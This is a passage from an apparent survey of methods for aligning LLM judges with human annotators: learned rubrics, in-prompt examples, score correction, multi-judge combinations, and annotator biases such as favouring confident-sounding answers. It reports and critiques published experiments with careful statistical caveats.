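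A rubric can't make up for a weak judge either. On RewardBench2, the same rubric raised Llama 3.1 8B from 43.8% to 45.4% and Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, from 74.4% to 80.9%.

### Rewriting a rubric after studying disagreements

A more direct approach is to look at the cases where the judge and the annotators disagree and work out what the judge is missing. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this by hand in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. They were developing a chatbot that facilitates three-person text discussions and needed a judge to compare two possible moves at a given moment, such as asking a quiet participant for their view and staying silent.

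The first rubric agreed with annotators at a kappa of only 0.29. Training with it anyway produced an instruction for the chatbot that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of turns. This rule came from the judge's own preference, and none of the annotators had endorsed it.

The researchers sampled 50 moments from the discussions and had 20 annotators judge ten each, so that every moment received four votes. A move needed at least three votes to win, and a two-two split counted as a tie. Comparing the votes with the judge's verdicts, they noticed that the annotators seemed to consider the state of the conversation before they considered either move. They rewrote the rubric to match:

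- The judge must first classify the conversation as one of six states, such as productive, confused or settled, and quote its evidence. It then scores a move's timing by what that state calls for.
- The score for content starts at 5, and particular faults cap it. A move that misdescribes the discussion can't score above 2, for example, however good the rest is.

With the new rubric, kappa rose to 0.70, and the judge matched the panel on 40 of the 50 moments. If chance agreement was about the same before, the judge had matched the panel on about 26 with the old rubric.

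Liu and colleagues report the 0.70 on the same 50 moments whose disagreements they had studied to rewrite the rubric, and their account of the judge mentions no other human labels. A rubric revised until it handles 50 known cases will usually do better on those cases than on new ones. The drop can be large, as it was for ICAI's principles on AlpacaEval. It might be smaller here, because a few broad rules written by hand are less likely to overfit the votes than 30 narrow principles, but nobody has measured it.

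The rewritten rubric matched all of the clear majorities, which is hard to achieve with such noisy votes unless the rubric has fitted some of the noise. Two annotators who judged the same moment agreed only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance if they had two options. Perhaps many of them used a third option for "no preference", in which case the votes contain more information. But even if each annotator had a 65% chance of picking the more popular move, so that two of them would agree about 55% of the time, a judge that always knew the more popular move would match only about 82% of the clear majorities, because a panel of four often favors the other move by chance.

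This kappa also comes from only 50 points, so its standard error is about 0.08. Even if the cases had been new, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-0.50s to the mid-0.80s.

Liu and colleagues used the judge to develop new instructions for the chatbot facilitator. On held-out discussions, the judge preferred the new facilitator's decisions to those of one with expert-written prompts, with a win rate of 61.4%. They then ran 462 live discussions with new participants, who reported less friction than those in the earlier study (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale) but rated the facilitator's contribution to productivity 0.30 points lower. Before the discussions began, the new participants had already expected 0.21 points less of an AI facilitator, which may explain much of that drop. Even so, their ratings didn't clearly favor the new facilitator the way the judge did.

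### Rubrics written for each prompt

The main question about a rubric tied to one prompt is where its human information comes from. Gunjal and colleagues had o3-mini and GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer.

One study tested judges of several sizes on pairs of answers to about 3,000 medical questions. In each pair, clinicians had approved the better answer, and the worse was a copy that o3 had deliberately degraded, for example by removing a safety warning. Rubrics improved accuracy at every judge size, and the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also improved accuracy, but by less than those written with one.

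The test compares an approved answer with a degraded copy of it, not two natural answers that annotators chose between, and this probably favours the rubrics. A rubric based on the approved answer lists the facts in that answer, and the degraded copy is worse because some of those facts are missing or wrong, so the rubric gives the judge something close to an answer key.

When the researchers used judges of different sizes to train a model, the benefit didn't shrink steadily with size. The table gives each trained model's score on synthetic medical rubrics:

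| Judge used in training | No rubric | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 points |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 points |

The comparison between expert-grounded and purely synthetic rubrics is more convincing. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9%. Synthetic rubrics raised the score to 32.0% when written without reference answers and to 35.9% when written with them, while the physicians' rubrics raised it to 34.8%. About two thirds of the largest improvement therefore needed no expert input, and synthetic rubrics written with a reference answer worked about as well as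 the physicians'. Showing the judge the reference answer without a rubric raised the score to 31.7%.

#### Rubricon

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, go further and write rubrics without any human preference labels. They assume that a strong model usually answers better than a weak one and use that in place of a label:

1. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a prompt, with example answers in view.
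2. A verifier, GPT-5 mini, checks every criterion on five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between the two pass rates is the criterion's strong–weak edge. If four of the five strong answers pass and one of the three weak ones does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The draft with the highest average edge survives.
3. The Add stage looks for gaps. It borrows criteria from the discarded drafts, checks each requirement in the prompt, generates bad answers that the rubric may have missed, and generates an answer meant to satisfy every criterion to see what it still lacks.
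4. The Prune stage deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10, and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run a second time.

In one example, a user's friend is struggling to breathe after eating peanuts. Pruning removed a criterion that the answer should not give advice that could increase the risk, since an answer with hardly any advice would pass it. The strong–weak edge can also mislead, because GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B differ in style as well as quality, so a criterion that rewards GPT-5.1's style would also have a high edge.

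Tkachenko and colleagues scored eight new answers to each task with their rubric and with an expert-written one, then correlated the two rankings. Across four benchmarks of professional, consumer and medical questions, Rubricon's average correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the next-best method, a recursive procedure called RRD, and 0.364 for the draft selected in step 2. Rubricon came first on all four benchmarks. Its correlation is still modest, and nobody measured how well two experts' rubrics for the same task would agree, so it is unclear how high a correlation to expect. On two of the benchmarks, the generator also had expert-written reasoning or example answers to work from.

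#### RubricBench

The fifth benchmark, RubricBench, comes closest to this section's question. It contains 1,147 pairs with human preference labels, drawn from datasets such as HelpSteer3 and chosen to be difficult. Rubricon agreed with the labels 59.8% of the time, and the next-best method, a coding agent with no constraints on how it wrote rubrics, agreed 59.3% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the half-point lead is too small to be meaningful.

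Both figures also leave out many pairs. Tkachenko and colleagues counted a pair only if the two scores differed by more than 0.10, because smaller differences could be noise in the verifier's scoring. The ibuprofen answers, at 0.44 and 0.56, would just qualify. Rubricon's scores differed by enough in 51% of comparisons, the agent's in 46% and RRD's in 56%. If the remaining comparisons were decided by coin toss, Rubricon would be right 55.0% of the time, RRD 54.9% and the agent 54.3%, so a developer who needs a verdict on every pair would see almost no difference between them.

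Only one method in the comparison, QSRG, had learned to write rubrics from human preferences. Its training rewarded it for agreeing with people, and it scored 52.9%, near the bottom. Its developers had trained it to grade long research reports, and it received only the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of what human labels could do for rubric writers in general. The comparison also doesn't include a judge working without a rubric, so its results rank the rubric generators but don't show whether any of them brought the verdicts closer to the annotators'.

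### How strictly do judges apply the criteria?

A rubric moves some of the disagreement from which answer is better to whether an answer meets the criterion, and models disagree about that too. Tkachenko and colleagues had three verifiers grade the same answers against the same physician-written rubrics. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave an average score of 0.74, GPT-5 mini 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.57.

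A judge that is equally strict with both answers can still pick the same winners as a more lenient one. Under all three verifiers, a model trained on Rubricon's rubrics beat one trained on RRD's, by 0.027 to 0.035. But strictness matters when a score has to pass a threshold, such as the 0.10 margin on RubricBench or a minimum quality level for release. If a judge fails both answers on most criteria, their scores end up too close for the rubric to separate them.

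Applying a criterion is difficult for people too. On more than 3,400 checks from a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5 mini agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.58. On a subset of 367 criteria, its kappa with the experts was 0.46, while people without the relevant expertise reached only 0.28. A developer who uses non-experts to check a judge's rubric scores may therefore be testing it against graders worse than the judge.

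A scoring rule can also make a judge strict by design. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans and extracted ten criteria per research goal from published papers. The grader marks a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also breaks none of seven general guidelines, one of which concerns cost and effort. A plan can therefore do what a criterion requires and still fail it for being too expensive. Goel and colleagues found that this gave better-grounded scores than asking for a yes or no. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the extracted rubrics, but this does not show how often they would agree with the grader about whether a plan meets a criterion.

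### Which gains hold on unseen human labels?

| Result | What the judge or model had to match | Were the cases new? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric: 2.8 points over the unaided judge | Benchmark labels, many of them for correctness | Yes, but from other datasets than the training labels |
| Facilitation judge: kappa from 0.29 to 0.70 | Majority of four annotators | No |
| Prompt-specific medical rubrics: higher accuracy at every judge size | Clinician-approved answers against degraded copies | Not annotators' preferences |
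| Training with medical rubrics: 23.9% to 35.9% | Physicians' criteria | Yes, but the score is for the trained model |
| Rubricon: 59.8% against 59.3% | Human preference labels | Yes, but with no unaided judge |

None of these experiments compares a judge with and without a learned rubric on new labels from the annotators whose labels produced the rubric. Findeis and colleagues ran that comparison for principles. For rubrics, the closest result is Auto-Rubric's average lead of one point over ICAI, on benchmarks where a rubric learned from GPT-4's labels did nearly as well.

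## Do labelled examples or corrected scores work better than written criteria?

Principles and rubrics describe the annotators' preferences in words, which the judge then has to interpret. A developer can instead put labelled cases directly into the judge's prompt. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or many-shot prompting when the prompt holds dozens or hundreds of cases. A developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and correct the judge's scores afterwards with a small function fitted to human labels.

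Labelled examples could steer a judge by showing it what the annotators care about, or only how they use the scale. Suppose the prompt includes an answer about storing cooked rice that annotators scored 4 out of 5. The judge might infer that safety advice earns points, or only that these annotators give 4s to ordinary answers. The difference matters when the task is to pick the better of two answers. A new criterion can change which one the judge prefers, but learning how annotators use the scale helps little because it raises or lowers the scores while mostly preserving their order.

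### What happened when researchers added examples

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave model judges three example judgments: one in which answer A was better, one in which B was better, and a tie. With these examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places 77.5% of the time, up from 65.0%, and Claude-v1 rose from 23.8% to 63.7%. GPT-3.5 improved less, and its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. It favoured the first answer in 50.0% of cases and the second in 1.2% without examples, compared with 16.2% and 28.7% with them.

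GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same when the prompt included examples. This isn't surprising, because GPT-4 had written the judgments in them. The researchers picked good ones, but the prompt contained no annotator's labels, so the examples gave GPT-4 little new information about how people judge.

The largest test of many-shot prompting has the same limitation. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, two runs gave different scores to nearly half the answers. The researchers then filled the prompt with up to 512 earlier cases, each with a rating and explanation that a model had produced without any examples. GPT-4o became more consistent as the number of cases grew. Adding unrated questions and answers hardly helped.

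To check quality, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the explanations written with and without examples, and it preferred the ones written with many examples. The experiment used no human labels. Song and colleagues argue that a judge may be useful if it is merely consistent, but Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B judge was highly consistent and its judgments still differed from the annotators'.

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, did use human labels. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B on 29 judging tasks, including the quality of summaries, translations and chains of reasoning. For each label on a task's scale, the prompt included one case on which the annotators had agreed. Agreement rose by 0.8 points on average for Claude and 1.1 for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4 for Llama.

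Results varied widely around those averages. Mixtral's agreement on the coherence of one set of reasoning chains rose from 39% to 86%, while its agreement on the relevance of summaries fell from 31% to 2%. Claude's best result was on the fluency of summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Without that task, its average gain becomes a loss of 0.3 points.

Calderon and colleagues, whose test for replacing an annotator appeared earlier, reported the opposite in January 2025: four examples improved nearly all of their judges. They drew the examples at random and labelled each with the annotators' majority vote. The table shows J, the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator it would replace, averaged over two Gemini 1.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

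| Dataset | What the judge does | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Names the relationship between two words | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| LGBTeen | Assesses emotional support for queer teenagers | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| MT-Bench | Picks the better of two conversations, or a tie | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| SummEval | Scores summaries from 1 to 5 | 48.3% | 76.5% |
| 10K Prompts | Scores the quality of prompts from 1 to 5 | 69.0% | 71.5% |

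Nearly all of the improvement was on SummEval. Elsewhere the average gains were between 0.8 and 2.5 points, and individual judges sometimes got worse. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on LGBTeen fell from 65% to 55%.

### Why the results conflict

Whether examples help depends partly on the type of task. They have generally not helped judges choose between two answers. Examples barely changed results on MT-Bench in tests from 2023 and 2025. Van den Burg and colleagues found that examples made all three of their models worse on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs, two of them by more than five points. Xie and colleagues, who tested Auto-Rubric mostly on paired answers, found that five labelled examples made five of their six judges worse.

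Judges that assign scores have more to gain from examples, because they can be wrong about the scale as well as about the answers. Calderon and colleagues attribute the jump on SummEval to examples that brought the models' scores closer to the human distribution. Their results without examples support this. The weak model Mistral 7B had the highest J on SummEval, at 62%, although its scores correlated only 0.12 with the annotators'. GPT-4o's scores correlated 0.54, but its J was 48%. On this dataset, a judge could apparently raise its J more by using the right part of the scale than by telling good summaries from bad ones.

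However, the examples probably did more than shift every score by the same amount. The four judges' correlations with the annotators also rose by 0.06 to 0.15, and a constant shift can't change a correlation. The judges may have learned something about what makes a good summary. But the dataset mixes scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, so a judge that was too strict only on fluency would also improve its overall correlation by becoming less strict there.

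A numerical scale doesn't guarantee a large gain either. 10K Prompts also uses scores from 1 to 5, but examples added only 2.5 points there. The default judges were already at 69% on that dataset, compared with 48% on SummEval, so they had fewer errors to correct.

The strength of the judge explains less. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, the two smaller models gained more than their larger versions, by about three points of J on average. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, examples helped only GPT-4o, which had the lowest score without them. But Mixtral, the weakest model van den Burg and colleagues tested, had larger gains and larger losses than the others, and its average barely changed.

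The most puzzling disagreement is over SummEval, which both 2025 papers use. Four random examples helped every model Calderon and colleagues tested, but in van den Burg and colleagues' tests, one example per label lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement on coherence, consistency and relevance by 6 to 12 points. Van den Burg and colleagues count only exact matches, while J also rises when a judge gets closer. The choice of examples may matter too. Annotators seem to have given about 80% of the summaries the same fluency score. A prompt with one example of each score makes all the scores look equally common, while four random examples would mostly show the most common one. Neither team tested this explanation, which would only require running the same judge with both sets of examples.

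### Showing a judge what people thought of other answers

Labelled examples usually come from other prompts, so the judge has to work out which lessons carry over. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *PrivacyAlign* by showing the judge human comments on other answers to the same prompt. They study AI agents that send messages for a user. A message can leak something private or omit something the recipient needs, and what counts as a leak depends on who is writing to whom.

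Tamber and colleagues recruited 599 annotators, who produced 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs of messages. The annotators marked leaks and omissions in each message, chose the better message of the pair and explained why. The researchers then asked four recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, to judge new messages written for the 200 test prompts. With the annotations in the prompt, every pair of judges agreed more often, and the average kappa between two judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

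Judges that read the same comments should agree more even if the comments are wrong, so the comparison with human labels matters more. The researchers carefully labelled 60 messages themselves, two for each of 30 prompts, and tested three conditions:

| What the judge saw | Kappa for leaks | Kappa for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other message | 0.54 | 0.37 |
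| Annotations of both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Annotators' majority vote, without a model | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second row is the fairest test, because a judge in real use scores a message that nobody has annotated. In the third row, the judge could copy the annotators, but that didn't always help. GPT-5.5's kappa for leaks was 0.67 when it saw only the other message's annotations and 0.59 when it saw the annotations of both messages.

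If the majority vote's 0.62 is the ceiling, the annotations closed about half of the gap for leaks. The estimate is rough because a kappa measured on 60 messages has a standard error of about 0.11. All four judges improved on leaks, but only two improved on omissions, and the other two got slightly worse. The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers, and other people might label the messages differently.

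Still, this is better evidence that human input can change a judge's verdicts than most few-shot experiments provide. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much judges use the information in their prompts, and that most judging tasks reward what models would learn in training anyway. Privacy norms vary with the situation, so the comments can give a judge information it would otherwise have to guess.

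Tamber and colleagues also compared the comments with a reward model trained on 1,150 annotated pairs. The reward model identified the preferred message in 77% to 83% of the test pairs, depending on the base model, which is about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (78%). The researchers then trained small agents using either the reward model or an untrained judge that saw the comments. The judge with comments produced better agents in all three model families. With the agents' ordinary prompt, for example, 32.6% of the messages from Nemotron-3-Nano-4B were free of leaks and omissions after training with the judge, compared with 26.1% after training with the reward model.

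The reward model was at a disadvantage, though, because its training used no omission labels or written explanations, and agents trained with it left out more necessary information. The judges that scored the finished agents also had human annotations in their prompts, which may have favoured the method that resembled those judges.

The method's main drawback is the number of labels it needs. At least two people have to comment on two answers for each prompt, and the comments don't help with prompts that nobody has annotated. The method is therefore much better suited to judging answers to a fixed set of test or training prompts than to judging answers to whatever users ask.

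### Correcting the scores afterwards

Suppose a judge scores answers one point too high, on a scale that ends at 5. A developer who notices this on some labelled answers can subtract one point from every score:

| Answer | Annotators | Judge | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The judge matched the annotators on one of the five answers before the correction and on four afterwards. But S and T are still tied, because the judge gave both the score at the end of its scale. No function of that score can separate them.

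The correction can't fix a wrong ranking either. If annotators give a padded answer 2 and a concise one 3, but the judge gives them 5 and 4, the corrected scores are 4 and 3, and the padded answer still ranks higher.

Van den Burg and colleagues use a more flexible correction, which can also translate between different sets of labels. Each row of a matrix Z marks the judge's label for one item, and each row of Y marks the human label. They fit a matrix W that turns one into the other:

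W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Because the judge gives each item exactly one label, the entry of W for judge label k and human label j simplifies to n_kj / (n_k + λ), where n_k is the number of items the judge labelled k and n_kj is how many of those a person labelled j. Since λ is one millionth, each entry is practically n_kj / n_k. The method corrects a verdict by picking the largest entry in its row, so it replaces each judge label with the human label that most often accompanied it.

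In one task, a nurse had labelled many questions "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". The correction learned to replace "non-serious" with "not medical", and agreement rose from 6–11% to 68–80%. One or two labelled items per category were enough for most of that improvement. The standard setup used about 100 training items per task and 300 test items.

Van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142% across the 29 tasks, but this is a relative figure. On the fluency of summaries, Llama's agreement rose from 2.6% to 80.2%, a relative improvement of about 3,000%. This one task accounts for more than half of Llama's reported average of 167%. Claude's median gain across the tasks was about 5 percentage points.

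Some of the largest gains may also come from corrections that mostly ignore the judge's verdicts. After correction, the three models reached 79.7%, 79.7% and 80.2% on fluency, and 85.0%, 85.3% and 85.2% on the risk level of medical questions. Three different models would be unlikely to score so similarly if their own verdicts still mattered. The correction probably gives nearly every item the most common human label, which scores well when one label dominates but doesn't separate fluent summaries from clumsy ones.

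For preference pairs, the judge has only two possible verdicts, and the correction leaves both unchanged as long as each is right more than half the time. On LLMBar, the corrected scores were identical to the original ones for all three models, with and without examples. The correction would change verdicts if the judge were usually wrong. For example, on the flipped AlpacaEval labels, it would learn to swap GPT-4o's choices.

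*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) shows the same limit on a wider set of methods. Of 17 ways to correct scores, 14 significantly reduced the judges' errors on unseen items, but the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after. Many of these methods can't reorder answers by design, but those that could didn't improve the ranking either.

A correction needs information that isn't in the score to fix the order. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds answer length as a second input, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality, and this improved the ranking. A similar correction could lower the score of the padded answer in the example above if the labelled data showed that the judge overrates long answers.

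#### How many labels a correction needs

Simple corrections need fewer labels than flexible ones. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a straight-line correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. With 100 labelled items, the straight-line correction reproduced the distribution better, and the two were equally accurate on individual items. With 1,500, the neural network did better on every measure.

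*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that isotonic regression, a popular method that fits the closest non-decreasing step function, memorised the labelled data when the judges' combined scores took only a few distinct values. For small samples, the paper recommends falling back on Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters.

Correcting a judge's scores can also make them worse. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), isotonic regression brought the emotion ratings of GPT, Claude and Llama models closer to the spread of human ratings, but it slightly worsened those of Qwen3-8B, which were already balanced. Even the best corrected model remained well behind a model fine-tuned on human ratings.

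Correcting a model's scores can make good answers harder to tell apart. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models scored diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate isotonic regression for each model on each of four criteria. This removed the average difference from the experts, as the method guarantees on the data it is fitted to. But the scale ends at 5, so raising the strict scores pushed them closer together near the top and reduced the differences between good diagnoses.

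### Combining several judges

A learned combination can change the order of answers, because it has several scores to weigh against each other. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. They then trained a model to predict an overall score from the ten. The table shows how much of the variation in the target scores each method explained on unseen answers, where 1 is a perfect prediction:

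| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of the ten | 0.498 |
| Straight-line correction | 0.544 |
| Sum of one fitted curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues describe this as a 15% improvement over simple averaging. A straight-line correction alone gives more than half of that improvement. Weighting the judges differently adds the rest, about 0.03.

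The target scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each answer, the researchers took one character's score at random. The combination wasn't given the character's identity, which limited its accuracy. When the target was the average of all 14 scores, R² rose to about 0.69. The experiment shows that a learned combination can recover the preferences of simulated annotators from about 1,600 scores, but not that it could do the same for people.

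It also tested flawed judges and labels. When some judges became too harsh or too generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. The learned combinations also held up well against random noise in the labels, but poorly against systematic errors. When half of the simulated annotators avoided extreme scores, R² fell below 0.40.

The version with one curve per judge is almost as accurate as the neural network and much easier to inspect. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked as the most important qualities, and harmlessness as one of the least. But Sprejer and colleagues measured importance by statistical significance, which reflects how confidently an effect can be distinguished from zero more than how large it is. Few ordinary answers are harmful, so a harmlessness judge would rarely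 have had anything to detect.

### Labels, readability and editing

| Method | Labels used in the experiments | Can it change which answer wins? | What a person can read | How to edit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted principles | 65 to 1,000 pairs | Yes | A short list of rules | Rewrite a rule |
| General rubric | 70 pairs | Yes | Criteria grouped by theme | Rewrite a criterion |
| Examples in the prompt | Usually one to five cases, or one per label | Yes, for better or worse | The cases, but not the rule behind them | Swap cases and test again |
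| Comments on the same prompt | Two or more annotators for every prompt | Yes | The annotators' reasons | Change or remove a comment |
| Score correction | About 100 to 1,500 scores, sometimes far fewer | Rarely, unless it has other inputs | A table or curve without reasons | Change an entry or refit |
| Learned combination | About 1,600 simulated scores | Yes | One curve per judge, or nothing | Refit, or rewrite a judge's rubric |

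Examples need the fewest labels, but the effects of editing them are harder to predict. A developer who dislikes a principle can delete it and know roughly what will change, whereas replacing one example can change how the judge uses the scale, how much it favors the first or second answer, and perhaps its criteria. Examples also make every call longer. In the 2023 experiment, three examples made each judgment four times as expensive, while correcting the scores adds almost nothing to the cost of running the judge.

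For picking the better of two answers, written criteria have the stronger record. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, an experiment by Xie and colleagues, ICAI's principles and the learned rubric both helped on average, while giving the judge five labelled examples hurt. Nobody has compared all of these methods on new labels from a single group of annotators. For matching people's scores, correcting the judge's scores is the easiest place to start, and it also works on a judge that already has examples. Van den Burg and colleagues found that correcting judges with examples improved agreement on 76% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the model.

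A correction can also show why a judge's scores differ from the annotators'. A developer can fit one to about 100 labelled scores, then check how often the judge still ranks pairs of other answers in the wrong order. If it rarely does, the judge's rankings already mostly matched the annotators' and it only used the scale differently. If it often does, adjusting its scores won't fix the problem, and the judge needs better criteria or comments from the annotators.

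## Which human biases are in the labels that judges are steered toward?

A judge steered toward annotators' labels may also pick up the annotators' mistakes. One suspected mistake is the assertiveness preference, which means favouring answers that sound certain whether or not they are correct. When Findeis and colleagues introduced ICAI, they cited *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), as evidence that annotators sometimes favour assertiveness over truthfulness. The experiment's main finding is the narrower one that annotators overlooked more factual errors when an answer sounded certain.

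### Certain wording hides factual errors

Hosking and colleagues first measured which flaws lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four models from 2023 and the rest human-written originals. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a second group checked them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

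The crowdworkers also struggled to judge facts separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. Being off topic didn't make these answers less accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer, which then influences how many errors they see in it.

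A second experiment tested whether an answer's tone affects how people judge its facts. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions, called preambles, that asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, a cautious and uncertain one ("as if you are unfamiliar with the topic"), simple words, or technical language. Five models wrote 1,500 answers, and separate groups of crowdworkers rated them for quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions could change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves and used the results as "expert" labels.

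The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so these error rates leave refusals out:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, experts | Crowd rate as a share of expert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
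| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The experts found twice as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found fewer than a third as many. Misstatements of the request followed a similar pattern. Experts marked them in 14.6% of cautious answers and 19.3% of authoritative ones, while crowdworkers marked them in 8.5% and 2.6%. Complexity had less effect on the crowdworkers, who marked factual errors at nearly the same rate regardless of it.

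An individual crowdworker probably caught a larger share of the errors than the last column shows. The researchers combined about four people's marks by majority vote, which drops any error that only one person marked. If crowdworkers missed errors independently and never marked a correct answer as wrong, each would have caught about 18% of the errors in authoritative answers, 30% in answers written with no instruction and 55% in cautious answers.

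They also had little time. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a typical pair of answers took them less than three minutes, since they earned 60 pence per pair and the median pay was over £13 an hour. People who rated overall quality, the task closest to labelling preference pairs, earned half as much per pair and presumably spent about half as long.

The expert figures come from a small sample. The percentages are consistent with 48 to 60 answers per instruction (14 of 57 gives 24.6%, for example). At that size, the 12-point difference in real errors between authoritative and cautious answers is only about 1.6 standard errors. The gap between crowdworkers and experts was 17 points wider for authoritative answers, which is a little over two standard errors. The direction of the effect is fairly credible, but its size is uncertain. The experts were the researchers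 who had proposed the hypothesis.

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers rated assertive answers higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, but hesitant answers often deserved their low scores. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model instructed to be cautious admitted that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. Hosking and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether assertiveness raises the quality ratings or good answers seem more assertive. The experiment also doesn't show that people prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, because nobody had to choose between the two.

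They also found that Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Llama 2 had been trained more on human feedback, so they consider this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality. However, the models also differed in many other ways.

### Do confident answers win in existing datasets?

Findeis and colleagues looked for biases in labels that already existed. They used the first four ICAI steps to generate and test 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They then picked out by hand the principles that looked like biases, and GPT-4o-mini applied these to 13,253 pairs from three datasets. Each cell below gives a principle's accuracy, followed by its coverage in brackets:

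| Select the response that… | Chatbot Arena (5,115 pairs) | PRISM (7,490) | AlpacaEval (648) |
|---|---|---|---|
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue | 37.9% (10.2%) | 36.9% (25.8%) | 28.1% (4.9%) |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| contains redundant information | 39.7% (12.8%) | 35.1% (3.0%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
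| provides a numbered list format | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

The first row is the usual evidence for an assertiveness preference, but only its Chatbot Arena result is strong evidence. There, the definitive answer won 57.1% of about 580 pairs, more than three standard errors above chance. The 58.6% on AlpacaEval comes from only about 70 pairs, so it could easily be luck. On PRISM, where the principle applied to about 2,300 pairs, the definitive answer won about half the time. Across all three datasets, it won 50.9% of applicable pairs.

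The wording of a principle also makes a large difference. Avoiding the complexity of an issue sounds much like taking a stance without nuance, yet answers that avoided complexity won only 37.9% of the time on Chatbot Arena. Annotators may like a firm conclusion but dislike missing caveats. GPT-4o-mini may also have applied the principle about avoiding complexity mostly to shallow answers.

Length and formatting had clearer effects. GPT-4o-mini judged one answer "overly lengthy" in 97% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so it probably voted for the longer one, which won 57% to 58% of the time. But answers with redundant information usually lost, so annotators did not like padding for its own sake. This contrasts with the AlpacaEval constitution from an earlier section, which put redundancy first, but the principle applied here to only about 47 AlpacaEval pairs, too few to settle the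 question.

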